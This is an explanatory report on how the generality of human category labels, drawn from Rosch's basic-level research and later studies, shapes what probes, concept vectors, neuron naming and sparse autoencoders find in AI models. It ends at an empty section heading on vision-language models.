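# How the level of human category labels affects what interpretability methods find in AI models

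## What are category levels, and where do human labels enter interpretability research?

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside an AI model, and they mostly describe their results in ordinary words. They might report, for example, that part of a network responds to dogs, flattery, or lies. Each of these words names a category at some level of generality. A picture of a Labrador is also a picture of a dog and of an animal, so anyone describing what a network does with the picture has to choose a level. People usually choose "dog", and many of the labels researchers use to interpret networks are at the same middle level.

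This raises the question of whether the level of the labels changes what researchers find in a model, and whether they could miss features that matter for safety, such as ones connected with harm or deception, because those features are broader or narrower than the available labels. No published study appears to have varied only the level of the labels while testing several interpretability methods on one model. Any answer therefore relies on inference from psychology, from how people make labels, and from experiments designed for other purposes.

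### Levels in a taxonomy

The vocabulary comes from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976) defined a category as a number of objects that people treat as equivalent, and a taxonomy as a system that relates categories by inclusion. Every Labrador is a dog and every dog is an animal, but not the reverse. A category's level is its place on this scale from narrow (Labrador) to broad (animal), and the more a category includes, the higher its level.

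In her later chapter *Principles of Categorization*, Rosch described the scale as a vertical dimension running from collie through dog, mammal and animal to living thing. A horizontal dimension separates categories at the same level, such as dog, cat, car and chair. She argued that categories at one vertical level, the *basic level*, are as broad as they can be while their members still have many attributes in common. Based on a series of experiments with everyday objects, she also claimed that people name and recognise things most readily at this level. "Dog" is a basic-level name, while broader categories such as animal are *superordinate* and narrower ones such as Labrador are *subordinate*. Among household objects, furniture is superordinate, chair is basic and kitchen chair is subordinate. Items of furniture share few attributes, while a kitchen chair shares most of its attributes with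 other chairs.

Three levels are a simplification. In lecture slides, Brenden Lake lists nine names for one cow, from "object" and "living thing" through "mammal", "ungulate" and "bovine" down to "Holstein Friesian cow" and "my cow, Betsy". Names broader than "cow" all count as superordinate and narrower ones as subordinate, so a label can be too broad by one step or by five.

### General is not the same as abstract

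People often use the word "abstract" for two different properties, which *On abstraction* (Bolognesi, Burgers and Caselli, 2020) separates. Specificity is how narrow a category is compared with others, and concreteness is how far people can perceive the thing itself with their senses. "Animal" is broad but concrete, because people can see or touch individual animals, while "harm" is broad and abstract. *Specificity ratings for English data* (Ravelli, Bolognesi and Caselli, 2024) gives an example of each combination: "maggot" is narrow and concrete, "body" is broad and concrete, "knowledge" is broad and abstract, and "neurotic" is narrow and abstract.

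Bolognesi and colleagues also show how to put a number on specificity. They use WordNet, a large database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, and count the broader terms above a word. One of their measures is

specificity = (1 + *d*) / 20,

where *d* is the number of broader terms and 20 is the greatest depth of the hierarchy. A noun with nine broader terms above it scores 0.5. The score is only as good as the hierarchy, and for a word with several meanings it reflects only the one that WordNet lists first.

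The distinction matters because psychologists developed the idea of the basic level by studying concrete things. Rosch deliberately chose objects such as chairs and birds because they were practical to study in experiments. Bolognesi and Caselli observe in *Specificity ratings for Italian data* that most later research on word meaning has also used concrete, basic-level words like "table" and "dog". Safety labels are largely abstract. They can be arranged in levels (deception, fraud, insurance fraud), but Bolognesi and colleagues left open whether abstract categories have a basic level. Abstract categories also tend to overlap. Rosch and colleagues excluded "food" from their experiments because it overlaps with too many other taxonomies, and "harm" has the same problem, since a single fraud may be a harm, a crime and a deception, and none of those categories contains the others.

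### Activations and directions

A neural network converts its input, such as an image or a piece of a word, into a list of numbers. Each layer then computes a new list from the previous one, until the last layer produces the output. The numbers in between are the model's *activations*. A *neuron* is roughly one position in such a list, and it activates strongly on an input when the number at that position is large.

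A list of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper, and a list of several thousand marks a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, where the same geometry applies. A *direction* in this space is a set of weights, one for each number. To find how far a set of activations extends along a direction, one multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results. For activations (3, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), the answer is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6.

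Many interpretability methods assume that concepts correspond to directions in a model's activation space. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, distinguishes a weak form of this assumption, that some concepts are directions, from a strong form, that all are. It describes the weak form as well supported and the strong form as false for some models. Directions have an advantage over single neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A space can also hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, which would leave room for many concepts. But the assumption doesn't specify which category levels have directions. A network might have separate directions for animal, dog and Labrador, only one of them, or a direction for a grouping that has no English name.

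### Methods that start from a concept

Sharkey and colleagues divide interpretability methods into those that begin with a human concept and search the network for it, and those that begin with the network's parts and try to identify what each part does.

A *probe* belongs to the concept-first group. It is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict a label. To train one for "dog", they collect inputs, mark each one as dog or not dog, record the activations, and fit one weight per activation so that the weighted sum is high for dogs and low for everything else. In the usual linear form, the estimated probability of a dog is σ(**w** · **a** + *b*), where **a** is the list of activations, **w** the list of weights, *b* a constant, and σ a curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights **w** are a direction. Sharkey and colleagues stress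 that a probe can find only concepts that somebody already had in mind and could define well enough to label. A successful probe also proves only that the activations carry the information, not that the model uses it.

A *concept vector* is a direction in a model's activations that researchers use to represent a concept. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) collected examples of a concept, such as photographs of striped things, and a set of random photographs, then trained a linear classifier to tell the activations of the two groups apart. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between them. This is mathematically a linear probe, but Kim and colleagues used it in a new way. They computed how a model's score for a class, such as "zebra", would change if the activations moved a tiny step along the vector. The share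 of zebra pictures for which the score would rise measures how much stripes matter to the model's recognition of zebras. Because any two sets of photographs yield a vector, even a meaningless one, they refitted it against many different random sets, typically 500, and discarded concepts whose scores were inconsistent.

### Methods that start from the network

*Neuron naming* gives a neuron the label whose examples best match the inputs that activate it. For *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) built a dataset of images in which people had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, more than a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each neuron, they found the image regions that made up the 0.5 per cent of locations with the strongest activation. They then scored every label by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the neuron's regions and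 the label's regions divided by the total area that the two cover. A neuron counts as a detector if its best score is above 0.04, and it takes the highest-scoring label as its name.

A made-up example shows how the level of the labels in the list can determine a neuron's name. Suppose the images contain 100 equal patches of animal, of which 40 are dogs and 10 are Labradors, and a neuron's strongest regions are exactly the 40 dog patches. The neuron scores 40/40 = 1 for "dog". If the list has no "dog", the neuron scores 40/100 = 0.40 for "animal" and 10/40 = 0.25 for "Labrador", so it is named "animal", with a score ten times the threshold. If 20 of the 40 dogs had been Labradors, the same neuron would have been named "Labrador", with a score of 0.50. The cutoff also puts very broad labels at a disadvantage. A neuron's regions cover about 0.5 per cent of the total area, so a label that covers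 5 per cent can score at most about 0.1.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels to do its work. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and it learns the dictionary from the activations alone. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from the company Anthropic. Their SAEs approximate the activations **x** as

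**x̂** = **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + … + *f*ₙ**d**ₙ,

where each **d** is a direction in the dictionary, each *f* is the amount of it in this input (never below zero), and **b** is a constant. Training minimises the error between **x** and **x̂** plus a penalty on the amounts. The penalty drives most of the amounts to zero, and that is the sense of "sparse". Each learned direction, together with the inputs on which it is active, is a *feature*. The dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on any one piece of a word.

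The features come out as a numbered list. People labeled feature 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary "the Golden Gate Bridge" only after looking at the texts that activated it most. Because there are millions of features, researchers have a language model do much of this reading. An *automated explanation* is the description that the language model writes from the inputs that activate a neuron or feature. To check a description, researchers can have a model use it to predict where the feature will be active in new text. Templeton and colleagues also had another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, rate from 0 to 3 how well a description fits the text that activates the feature. However, a check that uses only activating text is a weak test of whether the description is at the right category level. If a feature responds only to dogs, the description "animals" is true of every passage that activates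 it, and the mistake shows up only on passages about other animals, such as cats.

*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes several more recent methods in which an auxiliary language model takes in another model's activations and answers questions about them or describes them in free text. These methods have no fixed list of labels, but their answers and descriptions are still worded at some category level.

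In *steering*, researchers add a multiple of a direction to the model's activations while it runs, or hold a feature at a chosen strength, and observe how the output changes. If adding a "dog" direction makes the model write about dogs, the direction has some causal influence on the output, which a probe alone cannot establish. Steering does not by itself show which category level the direction represents, because adding a broader "animal" direction might also make the model write about dogs often.

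### Where the labels come in

Human labels can enter these methods through the examples researchers collect for a concept, the examples without the concept that they compare them against (the contrast set), and the name they give to what they find.

| Method | Examples with the concept | Contrast set | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | researchers choose them | researchers choose it | fixed before training |
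| Concept vector | researchers choose them | random inputs or a related concept | fixed before training |
| Neuron naming | regions that carry the label | regions that do not | best match from a fixed list |
| SAE | none | none | people or a language model add it afterwards |

Examples alone cannot show which category level is meant, because any collection of Labradors is also a collection of dogs and of animals. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, argues more generally that a set of instances never fully determines the meaning of the concept they are supposed to illustrate. For example, a network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see an aeroplane. Räz thinks researchers can reduce this problem, but not remove it, by combining methods and using artificial images.

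The contrast set therefore largely determines the level. If researchers compare Labradors with random photographs, a classifier can succeed by using any feature that separates animals from buildings and cars. If they compare Labradors with other breeds, only features that distinguish Labradors from those breeds will help. Two researchers could therefore both report a "Labrador direction" and mean quite different things by it. Kim and colleagues' method allows both kinds of comparison. Related concepts such as brown hair and black hair tend to give similar vectors, so for fine distinctions they replace the random photographs with examples of the related concept.

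Names come either from a *label set*, which is the full list of category names available to a study, or from whoever writes the description. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron will score poorly if it matches a concept missing from their dataset, and *CoSy* (2024), a paper on how to evaluate descriptions of neurons, notes the same restriction. Räz compares this restriction to a problem that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen raised about scientific explanation, where the best hypothesis on a list may still be false if the true one is missing. The people who draw up the list also make direct decisions about level. When Bau and colleagues merged the labels from their source datasets, they excluded 29 synonyms that they judged too general, such as "machine" for "car".

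An SAE uses human labels only to name its features, but researchers' choices of training text, dictionary size and penalty strength still affect how general those features are. A larger dictionary may replace one broad feature with several narrower ones (*feature splitting*), and a broad feature may fail to activate on cases that a narrower one covers (*feature absorption*). A badly chosen name does less damage to an SAE than a badly chosen label does to a probe. If someone calls a feature for insurance fraud "dishonesty", the feature is unchanged, and a colleague who reads more of its examples can correct the name. But a probe trained on a broad mixture of dishonest texts is a different direction from one trained on insurance fraud, so to get the narrower probe, someone has to think of the narrower category, collect examples and train again.

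## Why do people name things at a middle level, and how fixed is that level?

How specific a human label is depends partly on how people choose names. The evidence for this comes from experiments on human perception, memory and language. It applies to interpretability only by inference, because a network might not group its inputs the way people do.

### What the original experiments measured

Rosch and colleagues ran twelve experiments, most of which used nine taxonomies, such as the one that narrows from furniture to chair to kitchen chair. In one experiment, 200 students listed the attributes of named kinds of object, with 20 students for each name. An attribute counted if at least six of the 20 listed it, and seven judges then corrected the lists. The final list for furniture had no attributes. Tables, lamps and chairs had seven each on average, and narrower kinds such as kitchen chairs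 and floor lamps had 7.8. Knowing that a piece of furniture is a chair therefore adds a lot of information, while knowing that it is a kitchen chair adds little more. For broad categories, people mostly listed general functions (tools make things and fix things), and for narrow ones they mostly added adjectives.

Another 200 students described the body movements they make when they use an object. The researchers counted a movement as shared if at least four of the 20 students given the same object name mentioned it at the same point in the same activity. People sit down on a chair in a standard sequence, turning, bending their knees and releasing their weight. For furniture in general, the only shared movement was looking it over.

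The table gives the results at each level. The first three rows cover the six taxonomies of fruit and man-made objects, and the first two of those rows are averages of the published counts. The last row covers all nine taxonomies.

| Measure | Superordinate | Basic | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes in common | 1.7 | 8.7 | 10.3 |
| Body movements in common | 1.7 | 17.7 | 17.4 |
| Time to confirm a correct name (milliseconds) | 591 | 535 | 659 |
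| Names given to pictures | 1 | 1,595 | 14 |

Lists of attributes might reflect habits of speech rather than the objects themselves, so Rosch and colleagues also compared shapes. They traced the outlines of 64 pictured objects, adjusted them to the same size and measured how much they overlapped when laid over one another. In 15 of 16 categories, objects from the same basic category (two cars, say) overlapped more than objects that shared only a superordinate category (a car and a motorcycle). Objects from the same narrower category usually overlapped more still, but this further increase was always smaller. The researchers then drew the average of two outlines and asked students what it was. When both outlines came from the same basic category, the students named that category 78 per cent of the time. When the outlines came from different kinds of furniture or clothing, students did no better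 than chance at naming the broad category, unless they could still recognise one of the two objects.

The third row of the table comes from a verification task. Students heard a name, saw a picture half a second later, and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. They responded fastest to basic-level names. The result for subordinate names is less certain than it looks, because phrases such as "cross-cutting hand saw" are longer than "saw" and may take more than half a second to understand.

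In a naming experiment, students wrote down what each picture in a packet showed. The researchers varied the other pictures, so that sometimes "furniture" was enough to pick out an item and sometimes only a name as narrow as "kitchen chair" was. This made almost no difference. Even when only a narrow name could separate the pictures, 530 of 540 answers were at the basic level. A further test showed that the students knew nearly all of the broader and narrower names. Word frequency did not explain the choice either, since the broader name was often the more common word. However, nobody had asked the students to tell the pictures apart, so the experiment shows what people write when asked only for a name, which is roughly what many annotators do. Vision-language models, which describe pictures in text, show a similar preference.

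The pattern appears by age three. Children of that age who were asked to find the two matching pictures among three were right 99 per cent of the time when the match was at the basic level (two cats) and 55 per cent when it was only at the superordinate level (a cat and a fish). American Sign Language had settled signs for 90 per cent of the basic-level categories in the six non-biological taxonomies, compared with 33 per cent of the superordinate ones and 8 per cent of the subordinate ones.

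Rosch and colleagues expected maple, trout and cardinal to be basic categories, because anthropologists had found that people who live close to nature treat kinds such as oak and maple as the natural units. For the students they tested, the basic categories were tree, fish and bird. In the students' responses, bird had 14 shared attributes, and cardinal, eagle and sparrow had on average only two more. The researchers had therefore put the basic level one step too low in three of their nine carefully chosen taxonomies.

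### Informative and distinctive categories

Rosch and colleagues explained the basic level as a compromise between narrow categories, which let people predict more about each thing, and broad ones, which let people ignore differences that don't matter to them. Attributes come in clusters (things with feathers usually have wings), and basic categories are the broadest ones that still follow those clusters.

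This proved hard to express as a single probability. One candidate was *cue validity*, the chance that a thing belongs to a category given that it has some feature. Treated as a plain probability, cue validity always favours the broadest category, since a thing with wings is at least as likely to be an animal as to be a bird. The reverse, the chance that a thing has the feature given its category, tends to favour the narrowest, since a robin is more likely to fly than a bird in general. Rosch and colleagues had anticipated the problem with cue validity and stated that their own version, a sum over attributes, was not a true probability.

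Murphy and Brownell (1985) proposed that a basic category is both informative and distinctive, two properties that Gregory Murphy later defined. A category is *informative* if many features go with it, so knowing the category reveals a lot about the thing. It is *distinctive* if it differs from the categories people contrast it with, so they can easily tell which one a thing belongs to. "Animal" is distinctive but not very informative, while "Labrador" is informative but not very distinctive, because Labradors closely resemble other dogs. "Dog" is reasonably informative and reasonably distinctive.

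### Category utility

Gluck and Corter (1985), in *Information, Uncertainty, and the Utility of Categories*, turned this kind of balance into a formula. Corter and Gluck (1992), in *Explaining Basic Categories*, derived it from a guessing game. Suppose a player must guess whether an unseen object has a certain feature, and knows only that a share P(f) of all objects have it. If the player guesses "yes" in that same proportion, the chance that the object has the feature and the player says so is P(f)². Now someone reveals that the object belongs to category *c*. The chance becomes P(f|c)², where P(f|c) is the share of the category's members that have the feature. *Category utility* adds up the improvement over all features and multiplies it by P(c), the share of objects that belong to the category, because a rare category seldom comes in useful:

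CU(c) = P(c) × Σ [P(f|c)² − P(f)²].

Always guessing the likelier answer would score better, but Corter and Gluck chose proportional guessing because people in experiments tend to do it.

A small example shows how the middle level can be the best one. Of eight objects, four are animals, two of those animals are dogs, and one of those dogs is a Labrador. The four animals share one feature that no other object has. The two dogs share four more that only they have, and the Labrador has one more of its own. Across the eight objects, P(f) is therefore 0.5 for the animal feature, 0.25 for each dog feature and 0.125 for the Labrador feature.

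| Category | P(c) | Gain from the animal feature | Gain from the four dog features | Gain from the Labrador feature | Category utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0.5 | 1² − 0.5² = 0.75 | 4 × (0.5² − 0.25²) = 0.75 | 0.25² − 0.125² = 0.05 | 0.77 |
| Dog | 0.25 | 0.75 | 4 × (1² − 0.25²) = 3.75 | 0.5² − 0.125² = 0.23 | 1.18 |
| Labrador | 0.125 | 0.75 | 3.75 | 1² − 0.125² = 0.98 | 0.69 |

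"Labrador" has the largest total gain, 5.48, but it applies to only one object in eight. "Animal" applies to half the objects but improves the guesses much less. "Dog" has nearly all the predictive value of "Labrador" and applies twice as often.

Which label scores highest depends on what the guesser knows and which objects are present. If the guesser knew nine features peculiar to the Labrador instead of one, "Labrador" would score 1.67 and "dog" 1.65. If the collection contained only the two dogs, "dog" would score zero, because the guesser would learn nothing from it, while "Labrador" would score 0.375. A researcher makes a similar change to a probe's contrast set by replacing random photographs with photographs of other breeds.

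Corter and Gluck tested the formula on attribute lists for fruit, furniture and musical instruments that Tversky and Hemenway had published. It picked out all nine basic categories, such as apple, chair and guitar. The test was easier than it sounds, because each superordinate category was also the whole collection and so had to score zero. Corter and Gluck noted this and repeated the analysis with an invented second superordinate category that shared no features with the first. The formula then picked out only five of the nine, and "fruit" scored higher than apple, peach and grapes. When they assumed instead that the two superordinate categories shared two features, apple and peach again scored higher than "fruit". The formula can therefore reproduce the human preference, but its results depend heavily on what else the researcher includes.

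Experiments with invented categories give better evidence, because the experimenter controls both the features and the names. Murphy and Smith (1982) taught people to classify 16 drawings of imaginary tools at three levels. People confirmed middle-level names fastest, in 678 milliseconds, compared with 723 for narrow names and 879 for broad ones. Category utility was also highest at the middle level, at 0.47. It was almost equal at the other two levels (0.30 and 0.31), so it did not predict the large difference in speed between those levels.

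Hoffmann and Ziessler (1983) built three hierarchies in which members shared their features at different levels. People responded fastest at the top level in one hierarchy, the middle level in another and the bottom level in the third. Gluck and Corter reported that one version of their formula, which also counts what people learn when a thing is *not* in the category, predicted the order of the reaction times in all three. The basic level can therefore be above or below the middle, but for everyday objects it is usually in the middle because many of their shared features begin there.

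Corter and Gluck acknowledged that the formula gives every feature the same weight, although people find some more noticeable than others, and that it does not directly count correlations between features. They did not offer it as a theory of how people learn categories. The formula also requires someone to choose a list of features first. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) builds on the idea, proposing that people learn the categories that have the most mutual information with the features of their experiences, meaning that knowing the category removes as much uncertainty about the features as possible.

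### Unusual members and experts

The level at which people most easily recognise an object can differ between members of one category. Rosch and colleagues predicted that people would recognise a penguin as a penguin before they recognised it as a bird, because penguins share so little with typical birds. Experiments by Jolicoeur, Gluck and Kosslyn (1984) and by Murphy and Brownell confirmed the prediction for unusual members of categories, including racing cars. Jolicoeur and colleagues called the category through which a person first recognises an object the *entry point*, which can differ from the basic level of the object's category as a whole. An annotator might well write "bird" for a sparrow and "penguin" for a penguin, so a label set built from people's first answers can unintentionally mix levels.

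Knowledge also changes the preferred level. Rosch and colleagues noticed this in one participant, a former aeroplane mechanic, who listed far more attributes for particular kinds of aeroplane than other people did and pictured them from underneath. *Object Categories and Expertise* (Tanaka and Taylor, 1991) tested the effect systematically with twelve dog experts and twelve bird experts in each experiment. All had at least ten years of experience, and each group served as novices in the other's field. In their own field, the experts added almost as many features for narrow categories such as robin or collie as for bird or dog. In the other field, they still added most features at the basic level.

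Expertise also changed the names people used. The experts saw eight target pictures of dogs and birds among 78 pictures of other things and named each as quickly as they could. Bird experts used narrow names for birds 74 per cent of the time, while dog experts named the breed 40 per cent of the time. Outside their own field, the two groups together used narrow names for 21 per cent of the pictures. Tanaka and Taylor suggest that the groups differed because birdwatchers practise identifying species, while dog experts mostly train, groom and breed one or two kinds of dog. The level at which people name things therefore seems to depend on how they use their knowledge as well as how much they have.

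The experts also did a verification task like Rosch's, but with more time to read each name. The table gives their average time to confirm a correct name, in milliseconds.

| Group and pictures | Subordinate (robin, collie) | Basic (bird, dog) | Superordinate (animal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog experts, dogs | 608 | 630 | 753 |
| Dog experts, birds | 824 | 737 | 826 |
| Bird experts, birds | 635 | 616 | 704 |
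| Bird experts, dogs | 731 | 638 | 665 |

In their own field, experts confirmed narrow (subordinate) names about as fast as basic ones, but not clearly faster. Tanaka and Taylor therefore concluded that expertise makes the subordinate level easier to reach, rather than moving the basic level down or creating another one. "Dog" remains the broadest category whose members have similar shapes, even for someone who can name every breed.

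The disagreement is partly about what "basic" means. Rosch and colleagues used the word both for the level at which things have a lot in common and for the level people prefer to use. The two usually coincided among the students they studied, but they can differ among experts. In interpretability work, the word an annotator prefers is therefore not always a good guide to the level at which examples are similar. The choice of annotators also matters, because a specialist in financial crime might label a text "invoice fraud" where most people would write "fraud" or "scam".

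### Plants and animals across cultures

City-dwelling students know unusually little about plants and animals, which Rosch and colleagues thought might explain why their students treated tree, rather than oak, as basic. Studies of the Tzeltal Maya in Mexico, which Tanaka and Taylor review, fit that explanation. Tzeltal speakers usually identify a plant at the level of oak, and their children learn names at that level before broader ones.

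Inference complicates this. Suppose someone learns that white oaks can catch a disease and has to judge whether all oaks, or all trees, can catch it too. The level that matters is the broadest one to which people confidently extend the fact. Atran, Estin and colleagues found that people raised in Michigan and the Itzaj Maya of the Petén rainforest in Guatemala both favoured the level of oak and robin. *Does rank have its privilege?* (Coley, Medin and Atran, 1997) reports the research in detail. Its first experiment had only 15 Itzaj participants, aged 54 to 80, so it can hardly represent the whole culture.

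Lack of knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, because Americans know the most at the level of tree and bird but generalised most confidently at the level of oak. One possible reason is that people expect oaks to have hidden properties in common, even if they could not tell an oak from a maple. An American may therefore call something a tree and still reason about it as an oak. Even within one culture and one subject, the level people use depends on the task, and a label normally records only the level they use for naming.

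### When the broad category comes first

Rosch and colleagues concluded that people first recognise an object at its basic level and then work out its broader and narrower categories. Later experiments cast doubt on that order. In *The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations*, Macé and colleagues (2009) flashed photographs of natural scenes and asked people to respond as soon as they saw a target. People took 40 to 65 milliseconds longer to detect a bird or a dog than to detect an animal, and most of their errors were responses to other animals. When the non-target pictures contained no animals, people detected birds and dogs as quickly as animals. The advantage of the broad category therefore depended on what people had to distinguish the target from.

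The original verification task may have made the basic level look easier than it is, because Rosch and colleagues always took their false names from a different superordinate category. A student who saw a chair might have to reject "apple" but never "table". This can't fully explain the basic-level advantage, however, because Tanaka and Taylor used harder false names, such as "dog" for a picture of a bird, and people outside their field of expertise were still fastest at the basic level.

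*The Dynamics of Categorization* (Mack and Palmeri, 2015) found that very brief exposures favoured broad categories, and that the basic-level advantage appeared when people had more time to look. The order of the trials also mattered. Experiments on rapid recognition usually keep the same target category for many consecutive trials, while Rosch and colleagues changed the name on every trial. When Mack and Palmeri mixed the target categories at random, the advantage of the broad category disappeared, so some of that advantage must come from preparing to look for one kind of thing, and not only from the order in which the visual system extracts information.

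A different kind of evidence comes from people with semantic dementia, a brain disease in which they gradually lose their knowledge of what words and objects mean. Rogers and Patterson (2007), in *Object Categorization*, found that these patients classified pictures more accurately at the general level than at the basic level. A patient might still know that a picture shows an animal without being able to tell that it is a dog. This is hard to explain if people must recognize a dog as a dog before they can recognize it as an animal.

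Rogers and Patterson explained both the usual pattern and the reversal with a neural-network theory of human knowledge, in which similar things have similar patterns of activity. Dogs, cats and horses all have patterns in the same broad region, so a damaged or half-formed pattern may be enough to identify something as an animal, but identifying it as a dog takes a more exact pattern. With enough time and an intact memory, people do best at the basic level, because dogs have patterns that are close to one another and fairly far from those of other animals. The theory predicted that healthy people would also do better with broad categories if they had to answer very quickly, and a further experiment confirmed this. The theory is about people, but it shows that a system can hold information at several levels even when its most usual answer comes from only one.

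### Traits, events and lies

Most of Rosch's measures don't apply to character or conduct, which many safety labels describe. Deception has no outline to trace and no standard body movements. Rosch and colleagues pointed out that even with a physical object like a cheque, how people handle it has little to do with what it is for.

Other measures do apply beyond objects. John, Hampson and Goldberg (1991), in *The Basic Level in Personality-Trait Hierarchies*, found that when people described one another, they tended to prefer the broadest trait that still described behaviour. They favoured "kind" over narrower words such as "generous" and over "good", which expresses approval but gives little information about what a person does. This is at least similar to the basic level for objects. Morris and Murphy (1990), in *Converging Operations on a Basic Level in Event Taxonomies*, combined several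 kinds of test and concluded that events also have a basic level. An event hierarchy might run from an errand to shopping to shopping for groceries.

These results make it plausible that people also have a preferred level for misconduct, but they don't establish what it is. Expertise may also affect categories of traits and events differently from categories of objects. Tanaka and Taylor's dog and bird experts knew many features that distinguished narrow categories from one another, but Murphy and Wright (1984), whose study Tanaka and Taylor discuss, found that expert clinical psychologists had less distinctive categories than novices. Specialist annotators therefore would not necessarily produce cleaner or narrower categories of harm.

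A further difficulty is that a label can apply by degrees, as research on the word "lie" shows. Coleman and Kay (1981), in *Prototype Semantics*, proposed that a typical lie has three elements: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. They wrote eight short stories, one for each combination of elements present or absent, and asked people whether the speaker had lied. The more elements a story had, the more readily people called it a lie, but the elements did not count equally. The speaker's belief mattered most, then the intention to deceive, then whether the statement was actually false.

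Coleman and Kay's results concern how typical a case is, not how general a category is, so they don't show that "lie" is a basic-level category. A penguin is an atypical bird, but that doesn't make "bird" any broader. The results do show that two datasets can use the same word at the same level for different things. Annotators who see only a statement can often check whether it is false, but they can rarely tell what the speaker believed. A probe trained on their labels might learn to detect false statements, even though falsity had the least influence on whether people called something a lie.

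## At what level do annotators and language models write labels?

Most label sets used to interpret image models come from datasets that other people built to train or test classifiers. The creators of those datasets chose a level to suit that purpose, and annotators usually had to pick from a fixed list. People's preference for basic-level names is therefore only one influence on the labels. Comparing datasets shows directly which levels their labels cover, but we can only infer from it what a probe or a named neuron would show.

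### How five datasets arrived at their levels

| Dataset | Labels | What set the level |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (2012 challenge) | 1,000 categories of object, 118 of them dogs | the lowest categories in a tree based on WordNet |
| COCO | everyday names such as "dog" and "chair" | a deliberate choice of names in common use |
| CUB | 200 kinds of bird, plus attributes such as bill shape | the aim of telling similar birds apart |
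| Broden | more than 1,190 objects, parts, scenes, textures and colours | the older datasets that it combines |
| Ecoset | 565 categories of object | how often people use a word and how concrete it is |

A photograph of a Labrador is therefore a "Labrador retriever" in ImageNet and a "dog" in COCO. Every photograph in CUB shows a bird, so "bird" would be useless as a label there. A hooked bill, one of CUB's attributes, is part of a bird rather than a kind of bird, so the attributes are not a further level of the same taxonomy. Broden, which Bau and colleagues assembled for *Network Dissection*, mixes even more kinds of label, including scenes, objects and colours, and "general" means something different for each.

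Ecoset comes closest to attempting a basic-level label set. Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) report in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* that Ecoset's creators chose categories by frequency of use, had people rate how concrete each one was, and dropped the more abstract ones. Frequency is a doubtful guide to the basic level, because Rosch and colleagues found that the broader name was often more common. Dropping the more abstract categories also removes the kind that most safety labels name.

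Other datasets use much narrower labels. *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses iNaturalist 2021, which has 2.7 million photographs labelled with the names of 10,000 species. "Human labels" can therefore mean anything from "dog" to a species that only a specialist would recognise.

### Sorting ImageNet's categories by level

Wang and Cottrell (2015), in *Basic Level Categorization Facilitates Visual Object Recognition*, wanted to train a network on basic categories before narrower ones, so they needed to know which ImageNet categories were basic. They took the 1,000 categories from the 2012 challenge and the 860 broader ones above them in ImageNet's hierarchy. Crowdworkers classified each as subordinate, basic or superordinate, using Rosch's criteria of shared attributes, movements and shapes, which yielded 308 basic categories.

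The 308 categories were at different heights in the WordNet tree. "Wolf" was at height 2, "dog" at 5 and "fish" at 9, so no simple rule, such as going up three steps from the bottom, would have found them. The number of steps in WordNet is evidently a poor guide to what people treat as basic, which also limits any specificity score that counts those steps.

Wang and Cottrell then gave each of the 1,000 categories the label of a basic category above it. On average, about three ImageNet categories went into each basic one, but 118 went into "dog". "Hatchet", by contrast, is one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and also one of the 308 basic ones. ImageNet's labels are therefore narrow for dogs and basic for some tools, and a researcher who uses them can examine much finer distinctions among dogs than among hatchets.

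The 308 categories are judgments by people who were given a definition. Nobody timed how fast people named the objects or counted the attributes the objects shared. Wang and Cottrell settled some disagreements by hand and accepted that not everyone would agree with the final list. Some categories also had two possible parents. For example, "minivan" belongs under both "car" and "van".

### Labels that are broader than what they mark

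A label can be worded at a different level from the pictures it is applied to. *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?* (2026) gives two examples from Objects365, another dataset of everyday objects, in which "mask" means only a face mask and "marker" only a marker pen. A model that takes "mask" in its ordinary sense might also accept a carnival mask. The paper's remedy is to tell the model the label's broader category and list up to five similar-looking categories that the label does not cover. The list works much like a closer contrast set, because it rules out readings that the word alone allows.

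People who name a neuron or a concept usually have to look at a group of pictures and describe what they have in common, which creates a different problem. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, studied this with a simulated AI that judged whether railway scenes were dangerous. Participants saw sets of five image snippets that supposedly showed what the AI had recognised, and wrote a short label for each set. The analysis covered labels from 31 people.

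In some sets, all five snippets showed the same action in the same place, such as people walking on the tracks. For these sets, 94 per cent of labels mentioned where the people were in relation to the tracks, but only 56 per cent mentioned what they were doing. In other sets, the snippets shared only a surface feature, such as red clothing. Only 42 per cent of the labels for these sets mentioned the feature, and some participants just wrote "person" or "man".

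Human descriptions can thus be broader than the pictures justify. The participants were thinking about danger, so they had good reason to record people's positions and ignore their coats. Another task might have led them to leave out different details. Müller also cites Abebe Rorissa, who found that people describe groups of images more abstractly than single images. If so, experiments in which people name one picture at a time may underestimate how broad the labels for neurons and features will be.

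### Names that vision-language models give to pictures

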